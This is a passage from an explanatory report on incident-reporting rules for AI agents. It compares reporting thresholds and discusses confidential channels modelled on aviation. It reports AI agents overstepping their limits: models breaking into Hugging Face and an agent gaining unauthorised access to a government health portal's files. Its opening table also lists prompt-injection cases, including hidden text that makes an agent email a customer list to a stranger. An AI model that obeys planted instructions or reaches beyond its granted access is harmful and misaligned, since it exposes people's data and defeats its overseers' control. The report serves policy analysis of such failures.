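| The agent ignores hidden text in an invoice and reports it | Below | Below | Perhaps, as a near miss |
| The agent pays $5,000 to a thief | Below | Probably below | Not on the list |
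| The agent overdraws an account because a tool returned an old balance | Below | Probably below | Not on the list |
| Hidden text makes the agent email a customer list to a stranger | Below | Possibly reportable, as a breach of fundamental rights | Reportable |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Below, according to officials | OpenAI notified the authorities | Reportable |

The last row comes from *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

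Almost every threat record at an ordinary deployment site would fall below these thresholds. The company running the supplier-payment agent probably doesn't develop frontier models, so California's duty wouldn't apply to it. If its agent leaks a customer list, its first legal concern is more likely to be an ordinary law on personal data breaches. No rule in the table would require it to tell anyone about a tool that silently returned old balances, although other users of the tool would want to know.

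US federal policy was still developing in the autumn of 2026. Hoefer reports that in October a White House task force told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for what they call control incidents. Eurasia Review describes these as significant actions by highly capable agents that break the limits on their task or oversight, and that neither an operator nor an adversary directed. An agent that obeys a planted instruction doesn't meet this definition because an adversary directed it. The visa applications might meet it, although they were triggered by a page that failed to load. A site can apply the definition only if its records include the intent behind each threat.

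### Mandatory or confidential reporting

The case for compulsory reporting rests largely on companies' failure to disclose incidents voluntarily. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health statistics portal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the company discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. OpenAI has since admitted that it should have been much faster and said it supports reporting rules set by law.

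The date from which a reporting deadline runs matters as much as its length. Under SAFE's draft, members would send a first confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. If these deadlines run from the day a company discovers the event, they would have shortened the Australian delay by several weeks, but not the time between June and August. A company that searches its logs less often would also have later deadlines. Only better detection, or a duty to look, would shorten the time before discovery.

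Requiring companies to report near misses is harder. The site in the earlier example, which met 500 threats in a year, would file 10 reports if it had to report only consequences and 500 if it had to report every threat. A thousand such sites reporting every threat would file half a million reports a year. A regulator also can't easily tell when a company has left out an event that hurt nobody.

Confidential reporting systems try to protect the people who report. SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than a million reports. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a vendor's newsletter, attributes that total to three protections: NASA holds the data instead of the regulator, reporters have legal immunity from enforcement, and NASA removes their identities. SAFE has no such legal protection, as Axios also notes. An NVIDIA executive told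 Axios that companies had pushed back very little, but no member had yet sent in a damaging report, so this is weak evidence of what a company's lawyers will allow when one is due.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the US, found that a single reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability. A company will hesitate to report voluntarily to an agency that can fine it. The paper recommends separate systems, which aviation already has. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, from pilots to airport employees. Having several channels also captures more information than having one. In a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that came from other sources.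 Similarly, the makers of an agent's tools, its operator and the people it affects each see different parts of a failure.

The most workable arrangement for agents seems to be a legal duty to report serious harm and unauthorised access to other people's systems, with a protected, confidential channel for near misses and tool faults. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, makes a similar distinction between formal incident reporting and the voluntary exchange of information. Critics can fairly object that the companies with the most to hide won't use a voluntary channel, and immunity could protect a company that ought to be held responsible for its carelessness. Aviation's protections for individual pilots don't settle whether a large AI company should have the same protections.

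Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns against using its aviation reports to estimate how often events occur or whether they are becoming more common. A well-run confidential exchange of near misses could likewise help a site decide which threats to prepare for, but it would not show how often the site's own agents meet them.
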